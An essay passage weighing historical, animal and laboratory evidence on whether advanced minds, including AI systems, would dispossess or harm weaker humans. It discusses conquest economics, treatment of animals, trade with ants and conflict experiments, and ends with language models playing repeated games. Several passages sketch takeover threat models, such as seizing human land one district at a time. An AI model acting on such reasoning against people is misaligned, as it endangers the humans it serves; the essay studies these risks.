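The Spanish Crown restrained its settlers because it wanted tribute and feared an independent nobility overseas. In 1542 it banned the enslavement of Indians and ruled that grants of Indian labour and tribute would end when their holders died. Settlers in Peru revolted and killed the viceroy, and the Crown withdrew its rule on the grants. From the 1570s the Crown itself conscripted about a seventh of the men in many Andean provinces each year, chiefly for the silver mines at Potosí. Meanwhile, epidemics killed far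 more people than the fighting did.

Assadi suggests that conquerors take more when the gap in sophistication is larger. But what the conquerors wanted explains these cases at least as well. In Georgia and Tasmania they wanted the land, and the people on it were in the way. In India, Mexico and Peru they wanted taxes and labour, so they needed the people to stay. After the Civil War, the railway engineer Grenville Dodge proposed forcing Plains Indians to build railway beds under army guard, but the government rejected the idea and drove them off the land instead. Advanced minds that wanted the land people lived on, but had no use for human labour, would resemble the settlers of Tasmania more than the British in India.

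Scarcity gave the settlers a stronger reason to want land than advanced minds might have. In 1820 the smallest plot the U.S. government sold cost $100, or about a hundred days' pay for a farm worker in Massachusetts. As a result, many families occupied land illegally.

The conquered peoples were also as intelligent as their conquerors. They lacked numbers, weapons and immunity to European diseases, but they could learn the conquerors' languages, argue in their courts and use their guns. In 1868, after two years of war, the Lakota forced the US Army to abandon its forts along a trail through their hunting grounds. Unaugmented humans facing far more capable minds might not be able to resist like this, and no colonial case shows how a conqueror would behave if resistance were impossible.

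### Whether conquest paid

The British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest could no longer make a modern nation richer. Annexing a province did not enrich the conqueror's citizens, because the inhabitants still owned their farms and shops. Confiscating that property would destroy the credit on which the conqueror's own banks depended. Angell pointed out that weak Belgium's 3 percent bonds sold for 96, while powerful Germany's sold for 82. Lenders apparently thought their money was safer in the smaller country. Germany invaded Belgium four years later. Angell had not claimed that war was impossible, so the invasion did not refute him, but it showed that a nation may attack even when it will not profit.

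Liberman (1996) concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* that a ruthless occupier can profit from an industrial society by repressing opposition and making its people collaborate. He examined Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire, and Soviet relations with Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Modern societies were easier to exploit in some ways, because they gave the occupier more means of economic pressure and their people more reasons to cooperate. Conquest yielded little profit where the territory was poor, the occupier was unwilling to repress the population, or strategic aims came before economic ones.

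Liberman measured the gain from conquest by comparing how fully a conqueror could use a captured economy with how fully it could use its own. A country that puts half of its own output into a war and extracts a quarter of a vassal's output is using the vassal's economy half as fully as its own. He thought it conservative to count a vassal as worth half as much, economically, as a committed ally.

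Occupied France shows how much an occupier can take. White's *The long shadow of Vichy* puts France's payments to Germany at over a quarter of French GDP a year. At first they came to 400 million francs a day, more than the Nazi authorities could spend, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. Germany also drafted 649,000 French civilians to work in its factories, in addition to prisoners of war, and took so much food that adults lived on about 1,500 calories a day. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* estimates that the payments alone cost the French as much as a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years.

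For comparison, the reparations Germany paid between 1923 and 1931 added up to 83 percent of one year's GDP, or about 9 percent a year. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2008), the economists concluded that France's payments were probably the most a conqueror can extract while leaving a state intact. Germany exploited the conquered Slavic countries even more ruthlessly, because Hitler meant to eradicate them and had no interest in preserving their economies.

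These figures show what Germany took, however, not its profit. The same policy of conquest led to a war in which Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, fighting mainly to protect themselves, destroyed the regime. *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev's sceptical review of Liberman, asked whether conquest was profitable in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. Liberman's own conditions partly answer this, since none of these places was a rich industrial economy.

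Liberman's evidence applies mainly to a period when human work still has value. Germany profited because French people kept running factories, farms and railways, and most of them had to cooperate to eat.

The political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that the gains from conquest have shrunk since the cases Liberman studied. Multinational companies now spread production across many countries, so an invader captures only some of the stages and may lose access to the others. Foreign investors would avoid an occupied country, and people whose work depends on new ideas are hard to coerce into productive work. Brooks thought these changes reduced the benefits of conquest among the most advanced economies, but much less in poorer regions.

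### Wealth, trade and war

*The Capitalist Peace* (2007), by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, tested statistically whether economic development and open markets reduce war. It compared pairs of countries in the decades after 1950 and recorded when they threatened or used force against each other. Countries with open financial markets had fewer such disputes, and so did those with similar foreign policies. He argued that open markets help because a leader who makes threats frightens investors. A leader willing to bear the resulting economic loss shows resolve, which makes misjudgment less likely.

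Gartzke found that rich neighbours fought each other less, and he explained this by the falling value of land compared with capital and skills. But wealth also gave countries the means to fight far away, where they used force over policy instead of territory. His data therefore support the view that abundance weakens the motive to take land, but not that it makes the strong peaceful in general.

Gartzke also reported that democracy had no separate effect once he had accounted for markets, development and shared interests. Allan Dafoe, in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011), traced this result to errors in the statistical model. After he corrected them, he again found that democracies were more peaceful with one another. Markets may still matter, but his criticism shows how hard it is to separate influences that usually occur together, since rich trading countries also tend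 to be democracies and American allies. Peace also helps countries grow rich and open their markets, which may explain part of the association between markets and peace.

The First World War is the usual objection to the claim that trade discourages war, because its main participants traded heavily with one another. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu replied in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that the crisis began among the less integrated powers of eastern Europe and drew in the others through alliances. Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade restrains a country only while its leaders expect the trade to continue. Japan depended on American oil and attacked in 1941 after the United States cut off the supply. On this view, T in the attack condition depends on expected future trade, so an advanced mind about to replace its human partners would already have little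 reason for restraint.

The peace among the major powers is also short by historical standards. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset found that large wars were so irregular before 1945 that the lull since then could be due to chance. The lull would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

### Rich states and their small neighbours

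Some very small countries live safely beside much stronger ones. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people and has had no army since 1868. In 2007 about 170 Swiss soldiers accidentally crossed its unmarked border at night, and no conflict followed. Monaco, San Marino and Andorra are also rich and almost defenceless, and neighbouring France, Italy or Spain could occupy any of them within hours.

These countries are the closest parallel to unaugmented humans among advanced minds, and their safety has several possible explanations. Occupying them would bring almost no gain and would alarm other countries. The large states share treaties, languages and often relatives with them, and voters in those states would object to an occupation. Because all of these reasons apply at once, the cases don't show which would be enough alone. Advanced minds might share only the first reason, that occupation would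 bring them almost no gain.

A small neighbour's independence also has limits. In 1962 France, angry that Monaco was sheltering French taxpayers, set up customs controls around it. The next year Monaco agreed that most French citizens living there would pay French income tax. France got what it wanted without fighting, as bargaining models predict when one side is far stronger.

Rich states have attacked small ones too, but usually for reasons other than property. In 1983 the United States invaded Grenada, an island of about 100,000 people, after a violent coup by a faction of its Marxist government. The United Nations General Assembly condemned the invasion by 108 to 9, but the United States suffered no serious penalty. It left soon afterwards and took no territory. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq. Its main stated reason was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which Iraq turned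 out not to have. The war cost far more than the United States could have hoped to take from Iraq. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, cited national security when he declined to rule out using military or economic force to gain control of Greenland, which has about 57,000 people.

Fear and standing, two of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel, explain these cases better than the third, gain. The same is true of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia already had more land than any other country, and Vladimir Putin had argued in a 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Russia did not withdraw even after Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves and it lost its European gas trade. Today's rich states are still far from post-scarcity, but they are closer to it than any earlier society, and greater wealth has not removed these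 motives.

Attempts at conquest have become smaller since 1945. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that had existed since 1816. Of these, 66 had disappeared, 50 of them violently, and most of the violent deaths came before 1945. Dan Altman, in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), found that attempts to take whole countries had become rare but attempts to take small pieces remained common. The attackers tended to choose areas small enough to seize without starting a war. Advanced minds could dispossess humans in the same way, one district at a time, if no single seizure was large enough to make other minds resist.

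Peaceful neighbours attract less attention than wars, so any list of historical examples probably exaggerates how often the strong attack the weak. A list of surviving small states understates it, because it leaves out the states that were absorbed. Liechtenstein, for example, is one of the few survivors of the roughly 300 states that made up the Holy Roman Empire in 1789. Larger neighbours absorbed nearly all the others, many of them between 1803 and 1806, when Napoleon was redrawing Germany's borders and no power strong enough to stop him objected.

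## How people treat animals as they grow richer

Unlike the peoples whom colonists conquered, animals cannot learn their conquerors' languages or use their guns. Hume used them as his example of creatures too weak to resist. Human treatment of animals is also the only observed case in which a very large gap in ability has coincided with growing wealth. The results differ so much between species that any explanation has to consider what people want from each.

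### Meat and income

People killed about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, roughly 11 for every person alive. The figure comes from *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), compiled from United Nations data by Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates. The number killed rose 1.85 percent that year, while the human population grew 0.87 percent. The count leaves out fish, which the UN records by weight. According to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, such counts also omit the male chicks that the egg industry kills.

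Rising incomes explain much of the growth in meat consumption. In China, the annual meat supply rose from 4 kg a person in 1962 to 70 kg in 2022, according to Our World in Data (2025). *Are We Approaching Peak Meat Consumption?* (Whitton, Bogueva and colleagues, 2021) compared 35 countries between 2000 and 2019. The average Indian or Ethiopian ate less than 5 kg of meat a year, while the average American or Australian ate about 100 kg. In 26 of the countries, meat consumption tended to rise more where incomes grew more. There was no such link among the other nine, which were all richer.

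Whitton and colleagues inferred that meat consumption stops rising with income at about $40,000 a person. The threshold is rough because it is the income of Japan, the richest of the 26 countries. But the finding suggests that people become sated, as the strong do in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle. This happens only once people are eating a lot of meat. New Zealanders cut their consumption from 87 kg to 75 kg a year, still more than twice the world average.

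Many countries are also replacing beef with chicken. One cow yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, so producing the same weight of meat kills many more animals. The OECD's *Meat* forecasts that poultry will account for about two-thirds of the growth in world meat consumption through 2035. It lists concern for animal welfare among the reasons consumption is growing more slowly in rich countries, along with ageing populations, high red meat prices and worries about health and the environment.

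People use some animals, such as chickens, for their bodies. They want a chicken's meat more than anything the live bird could offer. As people have grown richer, more of them have been able to buy meat, and wealth has so far done little to make them want something else.

### Competition for land

According to Big Think, meat and dairy production takes up about 37 million square kilometres, nearly the area of the Americas. Much of that land once supported wild animals. People hunted some for food, but many others died out locally because farmers wanted their habitat.

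Livestock and pets now make up 59 percent of the world's mammals by weight, humans 36 percent and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Wild land mammals account for 2 percent, about the same as dogs. The estimate for wild mammals is the least certain, because researchers had population counts for only about 6 percent of land species and used a statistical model for the rest, but Our World in Data expects any error to be at most a few percentage points.

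*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon did the research, puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes.

The change in the total weight of mammals is a problem for the argument that abundance removes the motive for exploitation. That weight almost tripled because people used fossil fuels, fertilizer and better crops to produce far more food. Humans and their livestock accounted for all of the increase, while the total weight of wild mammals fell by more than half.

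### What people choose to protect

Over the same period, people began to set land aside for wildlife. The United States created Yellowstone, the first national park, in 1872, and governments now list about 296,000 protected areas on land. Together with other areas that countries report as conserved, these cover 18.45 percent of the world's land and inland waters, according to *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas* (2026), from the official database Protected Planet.

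Helen O'Neill and colleagues estimate that 26.8 percent of the world's land is protected or conserved, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *We're way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew* (2026). But Veja's *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras* notes that they extrapolated from about a tenth of the world's land, using data from 2022. About 7 percentage points of their total are places that might qualify as conserved but that governments have not yet recognized.

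Land protection has grown as the world has become richer, but it does not simply follow national income. Latin America is far from the richest region, yet it has protected 29 percent of its land, according to UA.News' *COP17 in Yerevan*. Poorer countries may have more wild land left to protect. Protection also depends on how useful the land is to people. Polar and alpine regions have the highest coverage, partly because they are poor farmland, while grasslands and temperate forests have less. Wild animals therefore tend to get the land people want least, much as the weakest agent in the jungle model gets what stronger agents leave.

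Animals also cannot make anyone obey the rules that protect them. Infobae's *Proteger el 30% del planeta para 2030 es posible* (2026) summarizes an assessment which found that governments report a third of the world's mangroves as protected, but only 0.3 percent are protected effectively. UA.News reports that the world spends about $24 billion a year on conserved areas and needs to spend $100 billion to $180 billion. That $24 billion is about 0.02 percent of world output, a far larger share than the billionth discussed in the debate over whether advanced minds would spare humans if doing so took very few resources. Sparing wildlife takes a larger sacrifice because many species need land that people want to farm.

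Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that the law protects animals only where human values and tastes favor it, as with pets and some ecosystems. Whales are an example. People burned whale oil in lamps in the 1850s and later made margarine from it, and whaling since then had cut the total weight of marine mammals by well over half. By the time an international ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, many people had grown fond of whales, and they had little to lose by protecting them because other oils had replaced whale oil and few large whales remained. Marine mammals have recovered moderately since.

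Ranchers and government hunters had killed nearly all the wolves in the western United States by the 1930s, because wolves competed with people by eating livestock. In 1995 and 1996 the government released 31 wolves in Yellowstone. Ranchers objected, but most Americans who wanted wolves back owned no livestock.

The dodo, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, mostly illustrates indifference, since nobody set out to exterminate it and hardly anybody had a reason to save it. Sailors ate some of these flightless birds on Mauritius in the seventeenth century, but the rats, pigs and monkeys that arrived on ships probably did more damage by eating their eggs.

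### Horses after the motor vehicle

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, because cars, trucks and tractors had taken over their work. Horses never earned wages, so their history is a poor guide to human pay, but it shows what owners did with animals they no longer needed. Owners bred fewer foals, so much of the decline came from old horses dying without being replaced. They also sold many unwanted animals for slaughter, and factories turned some into pet food, glue and fertilizer.

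The number of horses later rose again as more Americans could afford to keep one for pleasure. An industry survey in 2023 put the total at about 6.7 million, mostly for riding, shows and racing. The earlier counts covered only farms, so the comparison is inexact, but Americans now keep about a quarter as many horses for pleasure and sport as they once kept for farm work.

Wild horses got a similar reprieve in 1971, when Congress protected them from hunters who rounded them up for pet food. Schoolchildren had written thousands of letters on the horses' behalf. This affection saved the horses from slaughter, but the government still removes thousands a year from public land, partly because they compete with cattle and wildlife for grass.

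Horses declined in number mainly because their owners bred fewer of them once they were no longer useful. Humans would not decline for that reason, because they decide for themselves whether to have children. Becoming useless would endanger humans only if advanced minds also controlled their food, land or fertility, or wanted the resources humans depend on.

### Why people do not trade with ants

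When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with humans, a common reply is that humans do not trade with ants because ants are too weak and simple to bargain with. Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, argued that this reply gets the reason wrong. Ants could do plenty that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks or chasing other insects off crops. People cannot seize these services and can only kill the ants and take their dirt and crumbs.

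Grace estimated what cleaning by ants might cost. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and she guessed that $5 a day would attract them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, and a colony that needs three weeks for a 1.5 kg animal moves about 70 grams a day. Grace thought this was more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Her figures are guesses, and she did not check how many ants it takes to strip a carcass, but the estimate makes it plausible that both people and ants could gain from the trade.

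She argued that people do not trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what they want done or promise to pay for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. AI systems can talk to people, so communication would not be an obstacle. She conceded that ants can do many things humans cannot, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything humans can. But she added that even an unskilled creature can be useful by moving out of the way, if someone can ask it to.

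If ants could talk, they could make agreements with people, but both sides would still have to keep them. In Grace's simplest bargain, ants leave a house in return for a plate of honey in the garden. They can enforce this to some extent by coming back if the honey stops. If poison would keep them away for $20 a year, a householder who cares only about money will pay for honey at 5 cents a day ($18.25 a year) but will buy poison if honey costs 10 cents a day ($36.50 a year). The ants can never charge this householder more than the poison costs, and cheaper poison would lower that limit.

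Communication would also make forced labour easier. People cannot currently force ants to clean pipes, partly because ants would not understand a threat. A colony that could follow "clean this pipe and we will feed you" could presumably also follow "clean this pipe or we will flood your nest". Human slaves could understand their owners, and this did not spare them from forced labour.

A few wild animals trade with people. In parts of Africa, a bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests and eats the wax they leave behind. Yao honey hunters in Mozambique call to the bird and leave wax out for it. But Brian Wood and colleagues reported in *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza–honeyguide interactions* (2014) that Hadza hunters in Tanzania often hide or burn the wax, to keep the bird hungry so that it will guide them again. At the Uluwatu temple in Bali, macaques snatch phones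 and glasses from visitors and return them for food. The monkeys have a stronger position because they can hold on to a phone until somebody feeds them, whereas the honeyguide leads people to the nest before it gets any wax.

Communication would not be enough to protect a party that had to deliver its side of a deal first and could not punish cheating or get anyone else to punish it. It would help much more against unintended harm. An advanced mind that had no wish to hurt humans might save them, while giving up almost nothing, by warning them to leave a dangerous area, provided they had somewhere else to live.

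### Where the comparison breaks down

Humans would enter any dealings with advanced minds as property owners under laws that courts already enforce, a position no animal has ever held. People can also make contracts, understand a threat before it arrives and ask one powerful party for help against another. Whales had human allies but could not recruit them or tell them what to ask for. These human advantages still depend on a protector stronger than the attacker.

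The main reason people kill animals, which is for food, may not apply to advanced minds either. Assadi accepts Grace's point about communication and adds that it is hard to bargain with someone who wants to eat you. A mind that runs on electricity has no obvious reason to eat people, so the killing of 88 billion animals for food is weak evidence of how it would treat them. The treatment of wild mammals that lived on good farmland is a closer parallel, because such a mind might want land and energy.

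Humans may also have created the stronger minds. Animals could not shape what humans would want, but people design and train AI systems, and an upload or enhanced person would start out with human memories and attachments. Humans could therefore have some influence over how these minds treat them. But making a mind does not give its makers any power over it later, and it may fear that they will build a rival.

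However, an advanced mind may lack the sympathy humans feel for animals. That sympathy probably developed from the instincts that make people care for infants and companions, which a mind with a different origin need not share. Without sympathy, people would not have brought wolves back to Yellowstone, and they would have had little reason besides racing to keep horses once they no longer needed them for work. Whales would be safe only while hunting them was unprofitable.

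Sympathy is also selective. Many people who would spend thousands of dollars on a sick dog eat pigs, although pigs appear to be about as intelligent as dogs. An advanced mind might similarly be devoted to a few humans, or to one kind of human, and care little about the rest.

These examples cover many animals, but they are evidence about only one powerful species, humans, which evolved eating meat and has been rich for only a few generations. People have also disagreed about how to treat animals, and whales survived partly because those who wanted to protect them could put pressure on those who wanted to hunt them. If advanced minds disagreed about humans in the same way, affection from some would protect humans only if those minds were willing and able to intervene against the others.

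## Experiments with people and with AI agents

In the history of colonies and of animals, greed, fear, sympathy and outside pressure usually acted together, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Economists can separate them in a laboratory by giving volunteers small sums of real money, letting them take, destroy or fight over it, and changing one rule at a time. More recently, researchers have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, through many of the same games.

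### Taking when nobody can hit back

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Dictators usually give away about a fifth, which many economists have taken as evidence that people care about fairness even when they have all the power. But in the standard game, the most selfish choice is to give nothing.

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports an experiment in which some dictators could take money as well as give it. The players were students at the University of Maryland, who sat in separate rooms and never met. Everyone received $5, and each dictator received another $5 and could give away any part of it. In a second version the dictator could also take $1 from the other player, and in a third, any amount up to $5. In the final version both players first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity. Dictators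 earned $10 for this and the others earned $5, which the dictators could then take.

| Version | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

When the dictators could take up to $5 of unearned money, at least half took $4.50 or more. When both players had worked for the money, 66 percent of the 47 dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 took anything. Most therefore respected earned property even though nobody could punish them for taking it.

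This is reassuring about the typical person but less so about a society. If 28 percent of advanced minds robbed humans whenever it was safe, what happened to the humans would depend on how the other 72 percent responded.

List also found that nearly twice as many dictators took $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the limit. He suggested that people put a moral price on taking, which for many is between $1 and $5. This fits the view that a scruple of fixed strength can stop a rich mind from taking what it hardly needs.

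A later experiment kept the possible final payoffs the same and changed how much a dictator had to take to reach them. The other players tended to end up with more money when the dictator had to take more to reach the same payoffs. People apparently dislike the act of taking as well as its result. Nobody knows whether an advanced mind would share that dislike.

### Paying to destroy

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested whether people would harm others for no material gain. They recruited 116 people at Warwick University, mostly students, and put them in anonymous groups of four. The players first won or lost money by betting. Two players in each group had more to bet with and also received a gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. All four could then pay to destroy one another's money, at a price of 2 to 25 percent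 of the amount destroyed.

Of these players, 62.5 percent paid to destroy other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. The share who paid was about the same at every price, although people destroyed less when the price reached 25 percent. They mostly targeted rich players. Players who received no gifts cared particularly about others' unearned money, and destroyed roughly one extra unit for every unit another player had been given.

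In a society of unequal minds, these results predict more hostility from baseline humans toward advanced minds than the reverse. That hostility could still be bad for humans, because it would give advanced minds something to fear. One of the lucky players said he had expected the others to destroy his money, so he "fried them first". Everyone's decisions took effect at the same time, so his attack was revenge for a loss he expected and did not protect his money.

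In Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, everyone made choices but only those of one randomly picked player were carried out, so players had no reason to retaliate against an expected attack. Almost half still paid to destroy money, so the expectation of being attacked does not explain most of the behaviour. But in Zizzo (2016), *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, players with an arbitrary advantage became more aggressive when the rules allowed stealing. Zizzo and Oswald thought such players might have been defending what they had because they expected others to rob them.

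*Preemptive Strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) better isolated fear as a motive for attack. Each of two players could pay a small amount to remove much of the other's money and the other's ability to strike back. Attackers gained no money. About half of the players attacked when both could, but very few did when only one could.

The second case resembles an advanced mind that has nothing to fear from humans and wants nothing they own. In the attack condition, G and F are both near zero, and most people in that position did not attack. However, the two players were equal except for one button, and the stronger player had been an ordinary student a few minutes earlier.

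### Bargaining between unequal players

Hirshleifer's paradox of power predicts that the poorer side will often gain on the richer one by putting more of its resources into fighting. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 people, which supported this prediction. But a unit of effort was as effective for the poor players as for the rich ones, so the experiments do not test what happens to people who are outmatched in skill.

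Unequal strength can also make it harder to reach a settlement. In Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, players bargained over a prize, knowing they would fight if they failed to agree. Unequal strength made fighting more likely when the players made their own demands, but not when the experimenters proposed a division that the players could only accept or refuse.

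Herbst and colleagues attributed this to uncertainty about what the other side would demand. Two equals can each demand half of the prize and expect the other to do the same. If one player has a 75 percent chance of winning a fight, that player might demand 75 percent of the prize while the weaker one demands 40 percent. These demands add up to 115 percent, so they fight, even though both would accept many other divisions. A rule that settled in advance who owned what could prevent such fights, even if it gave the weaker side only a little.

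In another experiment, players competing for a prize they could not divide could toss a fair coin for it instead of fighting. This option reduced fighting even between very unequal players, although a much stronger player should refuse the coin because a fight offers better odds. Some people will give up an advantage to avoid a conflict, at least when the prize is a few dollars.

### The future and the cost of war

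Whether a long future favours peace depends on what happens to the loser of a conflict. McBride and Skaperdas theorised that a permanent victory makes war attractive, and tested this with 72 students at the University of California, Irvine. Pairs of players competed for 100 points. Each player gave up 30 points for arms, so if they split the prize equally, each kept 20. If either player chose conflict, the fight destroyed 30 of the 100 points and a random draw picked the winner. In any later rounds, the winner received all 100 points and no longer needed arms, while the loser received nothing.

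| Chance of another round | Expected points from peace | Expected points from conflict | Choices for conflict | Pairs that stayed at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Few pairs stayed at peace when another round was likely, because either player could start a fight alone. Players chose conflict more than a quarter of the time even when peace was worth four times as much. McBride and Skaperdas suggested that some players enjoyed risk or had not understood the game.

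*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Pedro Dal Bó, 2005) used the same three chances of another round in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found the opposite. Cooperation rose from about 9 percent to about 38 percent as another round became more likely. Players in this game could punish a partner who had cheated them, whereas the loser of a fight in McBride and Skaperdas could do nothing. Humans who could not recover from an attack would be in the same position as that loser.

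In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues extended the experiment with 108 students at George Mason University. Players first bought up to five units of arms and then decided whether to fight over a resource worth 100. In one version, a fight always destroyed 10 of the 100. In the other, it destroyed 10 for every unit of arms the two players had bought. Players chose to fight 72.4 percent of the time in the first version and 37.5 percent in the second.

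Smith and colleagues concluded that players fight less when weapons make war more destructive. A simpler description is that war destroyed much more in the second version. Players in that version bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have ruined about 60 percent of the prize, compared with 10 percent in the first version. An advanced mind that could seize human property without damaging it would be closer to the first version, where players chose conflict nearly three-quarters of the time.

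When Smith and colleagues tripled the price of arms in the second version, players bought fewer weapons but chose conflict 55 percent of the time. War became more attractive because staying armed year after year cost more and a fight with fewer weapons destroyed less. If this result holds more widely, making weapons expensive would not be enough to keep the peace between parties who cannot agree to disarm.

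They also mention an earlier experiment in which the loser could destroy some or all of the prize before the winner collected it. Players cooperated more under this rule. This laboratory result supports Assadi's suggestion that weaker AI systems could threaten to wreck their own hardware, although nobody in the experiment could take away the loser's ability to destroy the prize beforehand.

In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), players were less likely to attack each other when they could trade for mutual benefit, though they did not necessarily stop buying arms. Two players earned money over several rounds and could spend it on weapons. The one with more weapons could pay to strike, which almost completely destroyed the other's ability to earn money and removed their ability to strike back. A balance of power was also effective in keeping the peace.

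Hiding the weapons made deterrence stronger. This makes sense because only the better-armed player could strike, and neither could be sure of being ahead. Hiding weapons would not help humans facing a mind that already knew it was far stronger.

### Whether bystanders step in

If humans cannot retaliate, other parties would have to punish an attacker for them. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, added an observer to the dictator game. The dictator had 100 points to divide and the recipient had none. The observer had 50 points and could use them to punish the dictator, who lost three points for each one used. Almost two-thirds of observers punished unfair divisions, and punished more when the division was more unequal. In a prisoner's dilemma, up to about 60 percent of observers punished a player who had defected.

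The punishment was not strong enough to make selfishness unprofitable. When a dictator kept everything, the observer spent an average of about 14 points on punishment, which took 42 points from the dictator, less than the 50 the dictator had gained by not sharing equally. Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that this may be because there was only one observer, and that observers punish less than victims do. Two observers would have made selfishness unprofitable if each had spent 14 points rather than leaving the punishment to the other.

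Observers seem to object more to taking than to not sharing. In another experiment, observers punished the most selfish choice more when dictators could take from the recipient than when they could only give, but many dictators who could take still made that choice.

Deterrence can work through expectations even if punishment is rare. In a study of about 1,100 children aged 7 to 11, children cooperated more when a third party could punish them, partly because they mistakenly expected third parties to punish often. In another experiment, observers changed how much they punished after learning what other observers did, and they responded more strongly when the others punished more than they did. This fits the idea that a society of advanced minds could settle into either ostracizing members who attack humans or ignoring the attacks.

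In *Parochial Altruism in Humans*, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) ran the observer experiment with members of two small tribes in Papua New Guinea. Their result is more worrying for humans, because observers punished unfairness more severely when the victim came from their own group. If advanced minds behave the same way, they will punish attacks on one another more readily than attacks on humans. Humans would then be safer if some of those minds saw them as part of their own group.

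People may punish on a stranger's behalf only when an experiment suggests it to them. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do Humans Really Punish Altruistically?*, redesigned the task to remove such hints. Victims were angry and punished the person who had treated them unfairly, but people who had only watched this happen to a stranger showed little anger and hardly punished. This result weakens the hope that peers would punish out of indignation, but the argument from reputation can survive it because that argument relies on peers who fear for themselves.

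Punishing somebody in these experiments costs a few dollars, while ostracizing a powerful trading partner could be extremely expensive. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran ultimatum games in poor villages in north-east India. A player who receives an unfair offer in this game can reject it, which leaves both sides with nothing. Villagers often rejected unfair offers when little money was at stake, but almost never did when the sums were worth months of income. They accepted these offers even though they were the victims and had more reason to be angry than bystanders would.

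### Wealth and scarcity

Experimenters can't make players as rich as people in a post-scarcity society, but economists have tested smaller differences in wealth. In one set of contests, players spent money from a budget to improve their chance of winning a prize. They spent more when the budget rose from low to medium but less when it rose again to high. Players with a medium budget also spent less if they received a payment that did not depend on the contest. Richer players probably spent less because winning mattered less to them.

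This result favors the argument from abundance slightly more than the simple theory of marginal utility would predict. But all the players kept fighting, and the richest had only a little more money than the rest.

*Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014) compared livestock herders from two areas of southern Namibia with a similar culture but different amounts of grazing. Herders could pay to destroy part of an anonymous person's money, with no benefit to themselves. Those from the area with less grazing were nearly twice as likely to do so. Scarcity may have made people more hostile even when they gained nothing from it, although the two areas could differ in other ways.

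*Higher Socioeconomic Status Does Not Predict Decreased Prosocial Behavior in a Field Experiment* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) reports a test of whether rich people are more willing to keep what belongs to others. The researchers delivered envelopes, some visibly containing cash, to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. Rich households were substantially more likely than poor ones to send them on to the right address. This is better evidence than most laboratory games because the households did not know that anyone was watching. But the experiment involved small sums, and people who already lived under the same laws as the intended recipients.

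### Language models in the same games

Language models learn from human writing, including game theory textbooks and reports of these experiments, so a model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may be repeating what people have written about the game. None of the models in the studies below was far beyond people in general ability, and most are now several generations old.

In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had several models, including GPT-4, play many two-player games against each other, simple programs and people. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round, even when the other player went back to cooperating.

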